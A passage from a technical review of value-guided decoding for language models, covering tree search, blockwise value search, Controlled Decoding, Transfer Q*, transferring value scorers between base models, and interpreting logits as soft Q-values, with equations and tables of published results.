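$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(sa)}$$

where $\pi$ is the PPO-trained model, $N$ counts earlier visits to a prefix and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours tokens that the model finds likely but the search has rarely visited. At a new prefix, the value network estimates the future reward, and the software uses that estimate to update the Q-values on the path back to the start. After all the simulations, the software chooses a token according to how often the search visited it.

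Standard MCTS sets the Q-values of unvisited tokens to zero. This caused trouble because the network's values could be in the tens, so the first token explored could look so much better than the others that the search never tried them. The researchers instead started each token's Q-value at the value of its parent prefix.

With 50 simulations per token, the share of continuations with the requested sentiment rose from 52% to 87% for positive sentiment and from 65% to 91% for negative. On dialogue, the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75, although human judges preferred the replies produced with search slightly more often.

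Best-of-50 selection hardly changed the sentiment results, but that comparison favours MCTS because best-of-50 used the value network to choose among finished texts, whereas MCTS used the actual reward whenever it reached the end of a text. Replacing the value network with the reward model made MCTS less successful, so the network's predictions for unfinished text helped.

Liu and colleagues also tried choosing each token by its value alone from among the model's top candidates. On dialogue, this lowered the average reward to 0.89. The result shows that these values could not replace the model's log-probabilities, but it doesn't test adding the two together. Liu and colleagues estimate that the tree search with 50 simulations takes up to 100 times as long as ordinary sampling, before savings from reusing parts of the tree.

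### Choosing between long blocks of reasoning

Searching at every token takes much more computation when a model reasons at length before answering. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore search in blocks of 4,096 tokens. Their base models are small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The scorer's training data came from 14 solutions to each problem, written by models of four sizes and each cut at four random points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished the solution from each point, giving 56 completions per problem and, after filtering, about 2.5 million in total. The scorer, also with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict whether each completion would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. Its value for a prefix is the probability of a correct completion, which is the expected reward-to-go.

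The software develops many solutions in parallel. For each partial solution, it generates two possible next blocks and keeps the one with the higher value. A final vote, weighted by the scorer's values, chooses the answer. With larger budgets, the software divides the solutions among independent searches to keep them varied.

The table gives average accuracy for the 1.5B base model on four high-school mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. All methods except the first had a budget of 256 generations. (The paper's abstract gives the search budget as 64, but its results table gives 256.)

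| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote | 43.2% |
| Search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

Majority voting accounts for 20.3 points of the total gain, weighting the votes for 3.5, and search for 2.5. The gain from search equals three of the 120 problems, but a control experiment supports it. Wang and colleagues kept the procedure and the final vote the same but chose the intermediate blocks at random, which was less accurate than choosing them by value at every budget they tested. The search also gave shorter answers, averaging 11,219 tokens compared with 12,793 for the base model.

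With the same scorer and a 7B base model, search reached 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for majority voting. With a 14B model, search reached 61.0% and voting 59.6%, but voting did better on the 2025 AIME competition, at 67.0% against 59.6% for search. Search also outperformed both kinds of voting after the 1.5B model was fine-tuned with PPO, so it can complement training.

Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best, and shorter blocks lowered accuracy. With 4,096-token blocks, an average answer involves about three choices, and the scorer adds less than 1% to the arithmetic needed to generate text. They suggest that guiding the model at every token might work less well because the scorer's errors could accumulate. Their results with shorter blocks are consistent with this, but they didn't test single-token guidance.

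### Why ranking is an easier test than addition

A search that keeps the highest-valued candidate uses only the order of the values. It chooses the second of two candidates whether their values are 0.50 and 0.51 or 0.30 and 0.60. At beta = 0.1, the addition rule would multiply the odds of the second candidate over the first by 1.1 in the first case and 20 in the second. A scorer that ranks candidates correctly but has the wrong scale can therefore work well in search but badly in the addition rule.

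Some training methods focus on this order. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) trains a scorer to rank the steps within a solution. Its values should rise over successive correct steps and fall over successive wrong ones, with a large gap between the two groups. When choosing among complete MATH answers from Llama 3 70B, the scorer reached 51.4%, compared with 39.8% for one trained to classify each step as right or wrong. This is good evidence for its rankings, but it doesn't show that the differences between its values are the right size to add to logits.

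With a yes/no reward, the soft Q-value always rises with the probability of success, so it ranks candidates in the same order as the expected reward-to-go. Search therefore often makes the same choices with either Q-value. Value-Guided Search, which uses the expected reward-to-go, would choose the same blocks with soft Q-values, although the two can give very different token probabilities under the addition rule.

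Search also makes the scorer's task easier, because blocks differ more than single tokens do. The base model generates text as usual within each block, so scorer errors can't distort individual word choices. Parallel solutions and a final vote can compensate for a bad choice of block.

Good search results, like the blockwise results on dialogue, are evidence that the scorer works, but they don't test the rule of adding Q-values to the logits. Q♯ tests this rule, and its improvement on GSM8K is direct evidence that the rule can work. Its smaller gains on MATH show that a scorer can be much better at choosing answers than at steering generation.

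## Experiments that move a value function to another model

A value scorer learns to predict how much reward one base model's completions of a prefix will earn. A different base model completes the same prefix differently, so a scorer moved to a new model should lose accuracy unless the two models' completions earn similar rewards. This matters because developers often replace base models and would prefer not to retrain a scorer each time.

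### What a new base model does to the values

Suppose a solution to a math problem can continue with "Let", which begins an algebraic method, or "Try", which begins trial and error. Each base model is equally likely to write either token. The table gives invented probabilities of a correct answer when the model finishes the solution without guidance.

| Next token | Weak model | Strong model, case 1 | Strong model, case 2 |
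|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Try | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In case 1, the strong model is twice as likely as the weak one to succeed after either token. At beta = 0.1, the soft rule depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two tokens' chances of success, so the weak model's scorer steers the strong model correctly. The expected-reward rule depends on the difference between those chances, so it favours "Try" by a factor of 7 with the weak model's values and 55 with the strong model's own. Blockwise guidance depends only on their order, which is the same for both models.

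In case 2, the order is reversed. Guiding this one token with the weak model's soft Q-values lowers the strong model's success rate from 70% to 63%, while the strong model's own soft Q-values would raise it to 76%. A moved scorer is also generally inconsistent, as defined in the section on error growth, because its values average correctly over the old model's next tokens but not over the new model's. Its errors can then build up over a long text.

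Measurements confirm that values depend on the model. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compares the estimates of process reward models, which score each step of a solution, with actual success rates. The estimates were consistently too high, especially when weaker models wrote the solutions. The paper explains that these scorers give the same estimate whichever model is writing. Calibration removed most of the bias. But an overestimate shared by all candidate tokens cancels in the softmax, so the bias alone doesn't show how much worse steering would work.

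Han and colleagues show how a scorer's accuracy affects reward when the base model stays the same. They trained scorers on three amounts of data and measured each one's squared error against the average reward of ten fresh completions per partial answer. As the error fell from 0.852 to 0.811 to 0.676, the guided model's average reward rose from 0.287 to 0.355 to 0.411.

### Controlled Decoding on larger models

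Mudgal and colleagues used CD-Q scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS to steer other PaLM 2 models without retraining the scorers. They steered PaLM 2-S towards longer replies and PaLM 2-XS towards helpful and harmless ones. In both tests, the transferred scorer's trade-off between reward and KL divergence was about as good as that of best-of-K, the strongest baseline.

The discussion of these tests mentions only "CD-Q", a scorer used for both tokenwise and blockwise guidance, so it is unclear which kind the tests used. Blockwise guidance is more likely, because on dialogue, tokenwise guidance had done little better than fine-tuning even with the original base model. The tests are therefore weak evidence that values moved to another model work when added to its logits.

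Best-of-K is a demanding comparison because it uses the reward itself, which doesn't become less accurate with a new base model. But Mudgal and colleagues didn't train a scorer on the new models' own completions, so the tests don't show how much accuracy the scorer lost when it was moved. On dialogue, the moved scorer did better relative to best-of-K than it had with its original base model, and the paper doesn't explain why.

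Length may be an easy reward to transfer, because almost any model will keep writing after "There are five reasons" and soon stop after "Hope this helps!" If the new model writes longer replies overall, all the values rise together and the steering barely changes.

### Adding the scorer to a fine-tuned model

Mudgal and colleagues also applied the scorer to a DPO-tuned model that had not been used to train it. Here the guidance was explicitly blockwise. The DPO model had a divergence of about 2.5 from the original model, and choosing among eight candidates per block added about 2.5 more. The combination did about as well as blockwise guidance with 32 candidates on the original model, while generating about a quarter as many tokens. In a related test with four DPO models, as few as four candidates gave a win rate of about 70%. Reaching that rate without DPO took 32 candidates.

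The total divergence of 5 is only approximate, because Mudgal and colleagues added two divergences that don't simply add up. For a steered policy $\pi$, the exact relation is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

The last term is an average over the steered replies, not the DPO model's own. Steering probably favours replies that DPO had already made more likely, which would make this term larger than 2.5. But the figure for blockwise guidance is an upper bound, so the true total could be above or below 5.

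There is a theoretical reason why a scorer might survive this kind of change. Suppose the fine-tuned model is exactly the tilted distribution for the same reward, with temperature $\beta_0$. Then its exponentiated soft values at temperature $\beta$ are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}\big[e^{\text{reward}/\beta} \mid s\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\text{reward}/\beta + \text{reward}/\beta_0} \mid s\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\text{reward}/\beta_0} \mid s\big]}$$

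Both averages on the right use only the original model's completions. A scorer that predicts the whole distribution of rewards, as in Q♯, could therefore supply the new values without retraining.

CD-Q predicts only the average reward. This kind of fine-tuning doesn't change which candidate has the higher average when the reward is yes/no, but it can for other rewards. In the small tree from the theory section, the left branch has the higher expected reward under the original model, but the right branch does after tilting at $\beta_0 = 0.1$. A real DPO model only approximates the tilted distribution, so the formula makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

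### Transfer Q\*: moving between rewards

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, start from a model that developers have already fine-tuned for some reward, and use it to estimate values for a target reward. They train no value scorer. At each prefix, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take ten likely next tokens from the fine-tuned model.
2. Let that model finish the text after each one.
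3. Score each finished text with the target reward model.
4. Divide the scores by beta, add them to the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities and choose the next token.

Direct transfer applies when the model was already tuned for the target reward. It is the expected-reward rule of Controlled Decoding with the fine-tuned model as the base model. As written, the algorithm needs ten completions for every token, or about 50,000 extra tokens for a 100-token reply.

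Indirect transfer handles a model tuned for a different reward. If both rewards define tilted versions of the same original model with temperature $\beta_0$, the original probabilities cancel:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{target}}(y) - r_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{\beta_0}\right)$$

The algorithm therefore gives more weight to completions that score better on the target reward than on the old one. Suppose the old reward was for politeness and the target is brevity. After some token, half the completions are polite but long, and half are brief but impolite. Each scores 1 on the reward it satisfies and 0 on the other. At $\beta_0 = 1$, reweighting raises the estimated value for brevity from 0.5 to 0.88. At $\beta_0 = 0.1$, a brief completion has about 485 million times the weight of a long one. If brief completions are rare, the estimate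 then depends almost entirely on whether the algorithm samples one, and the published version samples only one completion per candidate token.

Chakraborty and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers only direct transfer. It bounds how far the steered policy's average reward $V$ falls below $V_{\max}$, the highest possible average without a KL penalty:

$$V_{\max}(x) - V(x) \le \beta_0\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\max}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) - \beta\,h(x)$$

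Here $\pi_{\max}$ is a policy that achieves $V_{\max}$, and $h$ adds up the token-level divergences between the steered and fine-tuned models. The second term reflects the earlier result that exact expected-reward guidance never does worse than the model it steers. The first term can be very large. If only one 100-token answer earns the maximum reward and the original model gives each token of that answer probability 1/2, the divergence is 69. At $\beta_0 = 0.1$, the first term is 6.9, which is too large to be very informative when the reward is between 0 and 1.

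The researchers tested direct transfer on six combinations of models and datasets, with beta set to 1. Transfer Q\* had the highest average reward in all six. GPT-4 also compared the replies to 300 prompts in three of the combinations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Transfer Q\* won or tied.

| Compared with | UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B | Helpful and harmless dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Nectar, Starling 7B |
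|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the original model | 86.67 | 72.00 | 75.34 |
| DPO model without guidance | 70.67 | 77.34 | 70.00 |
| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.00 | 71.33 | 74.00 |
| Approximate Controlled Decoding | 66.67 | 65.34 | 67.34 |

These rates include ties, so they look better than ordinary win rates. A rate of 67% means Transfer Q\* lost 33% of comparisons, so it won more than it lost only if fewer than about a third were ties. The researchers also didn't have the original code for Controlled Decoding, so they used an approximation without a trained scorer. The comparison with the unguided DPO model is more informative because it shows what guidance added to a model already tuned for the same reward.

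The indirect transfer experiments included four tests with an artificially changed reward model and two with real pairs of rewards. The method again had the highest average reward. In the artificial tests, the version without reweighting did worse, which suggests that the weights helped. These results rely on average reward, with no comparison by an outside judge.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) later adopted the same estimate for steering with constraints on several rewards. Transfer Q\* doesn't test moving a scorer to another model, because it steers the same model that completes the text.

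### Closed models and different vocabularies

In the work described in the first section, Han and colleagues trained the scorer on GPT-3.5's own responses, so they did not move it between base models either.

The scorer in this experiment came from a different model family, Pythia, whose vocabulary differs from GPT-3.5's. It could still score GPT-3.5's candidate tokens because it takes a text and returns one number, so the software can convert each candidate to text and split it again using the scorer's vocabulary. A scorer with one output for each token in its vocabulary, such as CD-Q, can't be moved this way without a mapping between the vocabularies. In another test, a one-billion-parameter Pythia scorer guided Llama 2 7B on dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the guided replies 68% of the time, and larger scorers did better.

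Retokenizing the text for the scorer can still cause errors. A candidate token may end mid-word, where the scorer's own tokenizer would never split the text. The scorer's estimate may then be poor unless it was trained on such prefixes. Blockwise guidance has this problem only at the end of each block.

### Transfer tests from 2025 and 2026

In Value-Guided Search, a scorer trained on a 1.5B model's completions also guided 7B and 14B models. The search beat majority voting by about six points with the 1.5B and 7B models but by only 1.4 with the 14B model. The smaller gain at 14B fits the theory that values transfer less well to a very different model, but a stronger model also leaves less room for improvement. Wang and colleagues recommend using an inexpensive model to write the training completions, provided that its answers are varied and sometimes correct.

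*AgentRM* (2025) reports a clearer success with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps. Its reward model learned only from states that a Llama 3 8B agent had reached, but it improved agents based on other models, including Qwen2.5 14B from a different family, and raised the score of a Llama 3 70B agent by 12.6 points. Because the reward model scores states, this result is further evidence about whether value estimates transfer between models, not about adding them to logits.

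*Divergent Paths* (2026) measures the loss more directly for a network that predicts whether an agent's attempt will succeed. It reports the probability that the network scores a successful attempt above a failed one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Predictors trained on one model's attempts averaged 0.795 on attempts by a model they had not seen. Training on two models raised this to 0.835, compared with about 0.86 when the test model was included in training. On unseen benchmarks, however, the predictor did no better than an untrained network. It had learned signs of success that other models shared but that were specific to the kinds of task in its training data.

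Other reward models have lost accuracy when scoring answers from unfamiliar models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that reward models often fail to generalize because their training data lacks variety. It cites an accuracy drop of up to 7% for the implicit reward models that DPO produces, which did worse than ordinary reward models on another model's answers. An implicit reward is based on the ratio between two models' probabilities, so ratio-based scorers may be harder to move to another model, even though they can limit error growth on their own base model.

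The successful transfers show that a scorer can learn something about the reward that doesn't depend on one model's logits, since estimates that reflected only the original model's behavior would not help a different one. But the transferred scorers mostly ranked blocks or states, and many of the models belonged to the same family, so those models probably completed texts in similar ways.

### Measurements that would go further

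The most useful missing experiment would compare a scorer moved from another model with one trained on the new model's completions, using the same architecture, amount of data and KL divergence. An unguided control would show how much of the possible gain the moved scorer keeps. Repeating the test with tokenwise guidance across model families would show whether the sizes of the values transfer as well as their order.

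Researchers could also compare the values directly by having both models complete the same prefixes after the same competing tokens. This takes many samples, because with the ten completions per prefix that Han and colleagues used, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tests calibration on six language models, but good overall calibration doesn't ensure that the estimated differences in value between competing tokens are accurate.

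A scorer could instead take information about the base model as an input. *$V_0$* (2026) puts a description of the model's capabilities in the scorer's context, so the scorer needs no retraining when the model changes. It estimates the value of a prompt before the answer begins. To guide text, the same approach would have to predict how each model's chance of success depends on the choice of next token.

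## What the results say about base logits as soft Q-values

The decoding rule adds Q-values to the base model's log-probabilities as if the two were the same kind of quantity. Mathematically, they can be, because the log-probabilities multiplied by beta are soft Q-values for a reward that is higher for more likely text. But successful steering doesn't show whether training also made the log-probabilities predict a reward that people care about, such as correctness.

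### Log-probabilities as a reward for each token

The KL penalty contains the base model's log-probabilities, so we can move them to the reward side of the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\text{reward} + \beta\sum_t \log\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \beta H(\pi)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the steered distribution over whole texts. The policy's reward is now the final reward plus $\beta\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ for each token, and the objective adds an entropy bonus to this reward. Rafailov and colleagues start from this form.

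The soft Q-value of a token under the combined reward is the token's own reward plus the value of the next prefix:

$$Q_{\text{comb}}(s,a) = \beta\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + V(sa), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q_{\text{comb}}(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

For a finished text, $V$ is the final reward. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the soft Bellman equation from the theory section, so $V(sa)$ is the soft Q-value $Q(s,a)$ that guidance uses. Dividing by beta gives

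$$\frac{Q_{\text{comb}}(s,a)}{\beta} = \log\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + \frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the decoding rule. In the refund example with beta = 0.1, the combined Q-values are 0.15 for "cannot", 0.38 for "will" and 0.67 for "understand". With beta = 1, they are −0.31, −0.70 and −1.40, and the order reverses because the reward for likely text now outweighs the reward for courtesy.

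Without a final reward, $V$ is zero at every prefix, since the base probabilities sum to 1. The best achievable score after any next token is therefore zero, so the base model's log-probabilities are soft Q-values that consist only of each token's immediate reward.

### Scoring whole texts or single tokens

Under a different choice of reward, the same logits account for later tokens. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with energy-based models, which give each complete text a score and sample it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The tilted distribution is an energy-based model whose score is the text's base log-probability plus reward/beta.

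With beta set to 1, they convert token rewards $r$ into logits $q$ and back as follows:

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_q(sa), \qquad r(s,a) = q(s,a) - V_q(sa)$$

where $V_q(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of $\exp q(s,a)$ over all tokens. (For the end-of-sequence token, $q$ and $r$ are equal.) The conversion is one-to-one, and both descriptions give every text the same probability.

Suppose the training data contains ten equally common short texts, nine beginning with A and one with B. Even if every text has the same whole-text score, the logit for A is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than the logit for B, because the first token's logit reflects how many texts can follow it. A next-token model can therefore learn to look ahead, although in this example its logits reflect how common the continuations are, not necessarily how good they are.

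Calculating rewards from logits takes one pass through the text, but calculating logits from rewards requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues prove that training on example texts avoids this sum. If a model that scores single tokens and a model that scores whole texts can both represent any function, the best fit to the data is the same distribution for both. They checked this on artificial language models small enough for an exact calculation. Transformers of the two kinds reached the same minimum loss, with very similar loss curves.

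They also bound the effect of errors in the logits. If no logit is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence over a text of $T$ tokens is at most $2T\varepsilon$, which is 20 for a 1,000-token text with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Hoeffding's lemma, used earlier for value errors, gives a much tighter bound of $T\varepsilon^2/2$, which is 0.05 in the same example.

Real training may not get that close. In the star graph, every training answer was correct, so a perfect fit to the distribution of graphs and answers would have picked the right first node, but the trained models did no better than guessing on new graphs. Blondel and colleagues attribute such failures to how hard it is to reach the minimum, and they acknowledge that their equivalence ignores optimization and approximation errors. A trained network's logits can therefore lack the forecasts that the logits of an ideal fit contain.

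### DPO puts the reward in a difference between two models

Fine-tuning on preferences gives a clearer case of logits that contain a chosen reward. DPO compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a fixed copy of the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

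The original derivation treated each answer as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss from token-level rewards. The sum of an answer's rewards equals the value of the prompt plus the log-ratios of its tokens, and the value of the prompt cancels when both answers have the same prompt. For the optimal policy, each token's log-ratio satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V(sa) - V(s)$$

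when the only reward comes at the end. The left-hand side compares two models' log-probabilities, and the right-hand side is the change that the token makes to the best achievable score.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters changed clearly at the altered words and barely elsewhere, although the model was trained only on labels for whole summaries. This example is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the method finds errors.

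They also point out that searching for the most likely text under the optimal policy is equivalent to searching for the text with the highest combined reward. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step, raised the win rate of DPO models by 10–15% with five beams. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The comparison varied only the number of beams on DPO models, so it doesn't show how much beam search would help a model without preference training.

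Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities matters because it removes the part of the score that reflects ordinary wording. Suppose a model's training text came from some earlier distribution $\pi_0$, tilted by a reward with temperature $\beta_0$. A perfect fit would have the log-probabilities

$$\log\pi(a \mid s) = \log\pi_0(a \mid s) + \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta_0}$$

The model's output gives only the total, so without $\pi_0$ we can't tell how much of a token's score comes from the reward and how much from common usage. A model trained only on web text has no obvious $\pi_0$, but for an instruction-tuned model, the untuned version can serve as an approximate one. Some of the fixed models in the steering experiments, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, were instruction-tuned, so their logits may already have contained part of a reward before any scorer was added.

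### Why successful steering does not reveal a goal

The derivation of the decoding rule requires only that the base model give every token some probability, which is true even of a model that picks tokens at random. In the three-letter task, the base model's logits contain no information about the ban on c, yet exact Q-values steer the model to a valid text every time.

Steering can succeed even when the base model usually does the opposite of what the reward favours. The calculation in the section on mathematics shows that exact guidance can make a rare success almost certain. Such an improvement shows that the values were accurate and that the base model could produce a successful text, but not that the base model was already optimising for success.

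The base model supplies what the reward leaves out, such as readability. If we steered a random-token model with a courtesy classifier, most of the probability could go to unreadable strings that the classifier happens to score highly. A trained language model makes such strings extremely unlikely, and the KL penalty helps keep them unlikely during steering.

### The constant that decoding never reveals

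Adding a constant $c(s)$ to all the logits at a prefix leaves the probabilities alone but changes the reward that we read from the logits. With beta = 1, the conversion of Blondel and colleagues gives

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - c(sa)$$

Suppose a solution begins with "Let", and we raise every logit at the following position by 10. The reward inferred for "Let" then falls by 10, and the reward for the next token rises by 10. A researcher who took these rewards at face value would conclude that "Let" was a serious mistake. Next-token training doesn't determine the constant added to the logits at each position, because its loss depends only on the probabilities, which the constant doesn't change.

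The constants cancel along a complete answer, except for the one at the prompt:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \log\pi(y \mid x) + V_q(x)$$

It is therefore safe to compare the rewards of complete answers to the same prompt, but this only compares their log-probabilities. If a correct answer in unusual wording has probability 0.001 and a wrong answer in standard wording has probability 0.01, the wrong answer's reward is 2.3 higher.

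Rafailov and colleagues show that the rewards produced by different constants belong to one equivalence class, with the same optimal policy and the same preferences between answers. We can conveniently set $V_q$ to zero everywhere, which makes each token's reward its log-probability. This choice is a convention, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it over the rest of the class as a description of what the model values.

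### Why separately learned Q-values do not add up

Learning a soft Q-function for the reward without the base model and adding it to the base model's log-probabilities afterwards generally fails. In the conversion of Blondel and colleagues, the immediate rewards add, but the value of the next prefix is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which doesn't split into one part for the base model and one for the reward.

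For two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same base model, let $X = \exp(r_1/\beta)$ and $Y = \exp(r_2/\beta)$. Averaging over the base model's completions after token $a$, the soft Q-value of the summed reward is

$$Q_{1+2} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[XY]}{\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]}$$

The last term is zero only when $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated among those completions. In the earlier example, replies were either helpful or harmless but never both, so the correlation was strongly negative and the sum of the separate Q-values was much too high.

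An equivalent formula shows how to make the addition exact:

$$Q_{1+2} = Q_1 + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{tilted by } r_1}\big[\exp(r_2/\beta) \mid s,a\big]$$

The scorer for the second reward must learn from completions drawn from the distribution already tilted by the first. If the starting point is a uniform distribution over token strings and the first reward is $\beta$ times the base model's log-probability, tilting by the first reward produces the base model itself. The scorer for the second reward must therefore learn from the base model's own completions, as in the formula that guidance uses.

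A Q-function learned without the base model can favour the wrong token. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely and each has ten possible endings. Nine of A's endings are correct, but after A the base model writes a correct ending only 1% of the time. Only one of B's endings is correct, but the base model writes it 90% of the time. At beta = 0.1, a Q-function learned without the base model counts all endings equally and favours A by a factor of 9, while the correct soft Q-values favour B by a factor of 90. A scorer trained with one base model and used with another can make the same kind of error, though usually a smaller one if the two models complete texts in similar ways.

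### Three claims about the logits

Discussions of language models as Q-functions can run together three different claims:

1. The base model's logits define a prior over text.
2. We can write the logits as soft Q-values.
3. Training made the logits estimates of a particular future reward.

The claim that the base logits act as a prior is true of any language model, since its logits give a probability to every text. Repeated sampling directly tests whether the prior is useful, meaning that good answers have enough probability for guidance to find them.

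Any logits can be written as soft Q-values, because the conversion produces a suitable reward for them. This follows from algebra, so no experiment can count against it.

Only the claim about training is a prediction, and it has to specify a reward. If the logits estimate the chance of a correct proof, tokens that lead to correct proofs should have higher logits than competing tokens at the same prefix, after allowing for common usage. In the refund example, the average Q-value is 0.36 when the base model picks the next token and 0.53 when we pick one of the three at random. The base model therefore tends to give less courteous tokens higher probability at this prefix, though we can still write its logits as soft Q-values for some other reward.

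### The case from inverse reinforcement learning

The strongest argument for the claim about training comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that ordinary next-token training already does this. The method they consider looks for a Q-function that maximizes the average, over the training tokens, of

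$$Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a temperature. This expression is $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the training token when the model samples from a softmax of $Q/\alpha$. Maximizing it is the same as next-token training, so the trained model's logits solve the problem. Li, Xu and colleagues convert them into what they call an endogenous reward.

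Their theorem concerns preferences between two responses to the same prompt and assumes that the expert's policy is optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus. The total variation distance between the preference implied by the endogenous reward and the true preference is then at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any log-probability. With $\alpha = 1$ and an error of 0.01, the bound is uninformative for responses of 200 tokens or more, because it reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation distance, at 200 tokens.

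The assumption about the expert matters more. By the same algebra as before, any way of writing is optimal for some reward, so the theorem is useful only if the writers' implied reward is the one we want. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the condition as near-optimal expert demonstrations. A carefully selected set of worked solutions plausibly meets this condition, but web text also includes jokes, advertisements and mistakes, and a model fitted to it learns how common they are. Li, Xu and colleagues note that a response gets a higher reward if it is frequent in the training data.

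They nevertheless report that their reward outperformed methods that prompt a language model to act as a judge, and sometimes outperformed reward models trained on human preferences. Their framework also covers verifiers, where the reward is the probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Such a verifier could work well even if the logits for the solution's tokens were poor forecasts, because the model may recognize a mistake when asked about it yet still give the mistaken token a high probability while writing.

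Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, start from the same assumption that a base model's logits are latent soft Q-values. They acknowledge that the resulting reward mainly measures how likely a statement is, not whether the reasoning is sound. To address this, they sample several solutions, keep those that pass a check on the final result, and reward the model for staying close to them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5–14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. The check adds information about success that the raw logits may not have contained, so the gain is not evidence that the logits already held it.

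### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Another use of inverse reinforcement learning subtracts a reference, as DPO does. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, fine-tuned four pre-trained models on 100,000 example answers. They also show that this training is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning. But raw log-probabilities are never positive, so a policy that maximizes their sum prefers short answers. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore use the reward

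$$\log\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is the same model halfway through the training. The reward is positive for tokens that the second half of training made more likely. In a problem about overtime pay, they changed a correct multiplication by 1.2 into a wrong one by 2.2, and the reward was low at the wrong digit.

Further training with this reward improved on ordinary fine-tuning for all four models. This supports the idea that fine-tuning on good answers leaves a usable reward in the difference between two versions of a model. It is weaker evidence about the logits of a base model, which has no earlier version to subtract.

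Their theorem that errors in the reward stay small when the policy is accurate requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward. The equivalence with fine-tuning holds without an extra penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover the rewards that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

### Measuring rewards read from logits

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) tested how well rewards read from a model's logits predict the quality of its own outputs. They compared ordinary next-token training with IQLearn, which adds a penalty on the square of that reward. The online version they tested also trained on some of the model's own outputs, to help it tell them apart from the example answers. The table gives rank correlations between an output's total reward and its task score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ordering.

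| Task and score | Next-token training | Online IQLearn |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| English–German translation, overlap with a reference (BLEU) | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K, correct answers with a calculator | −0.02 | 0.17 |

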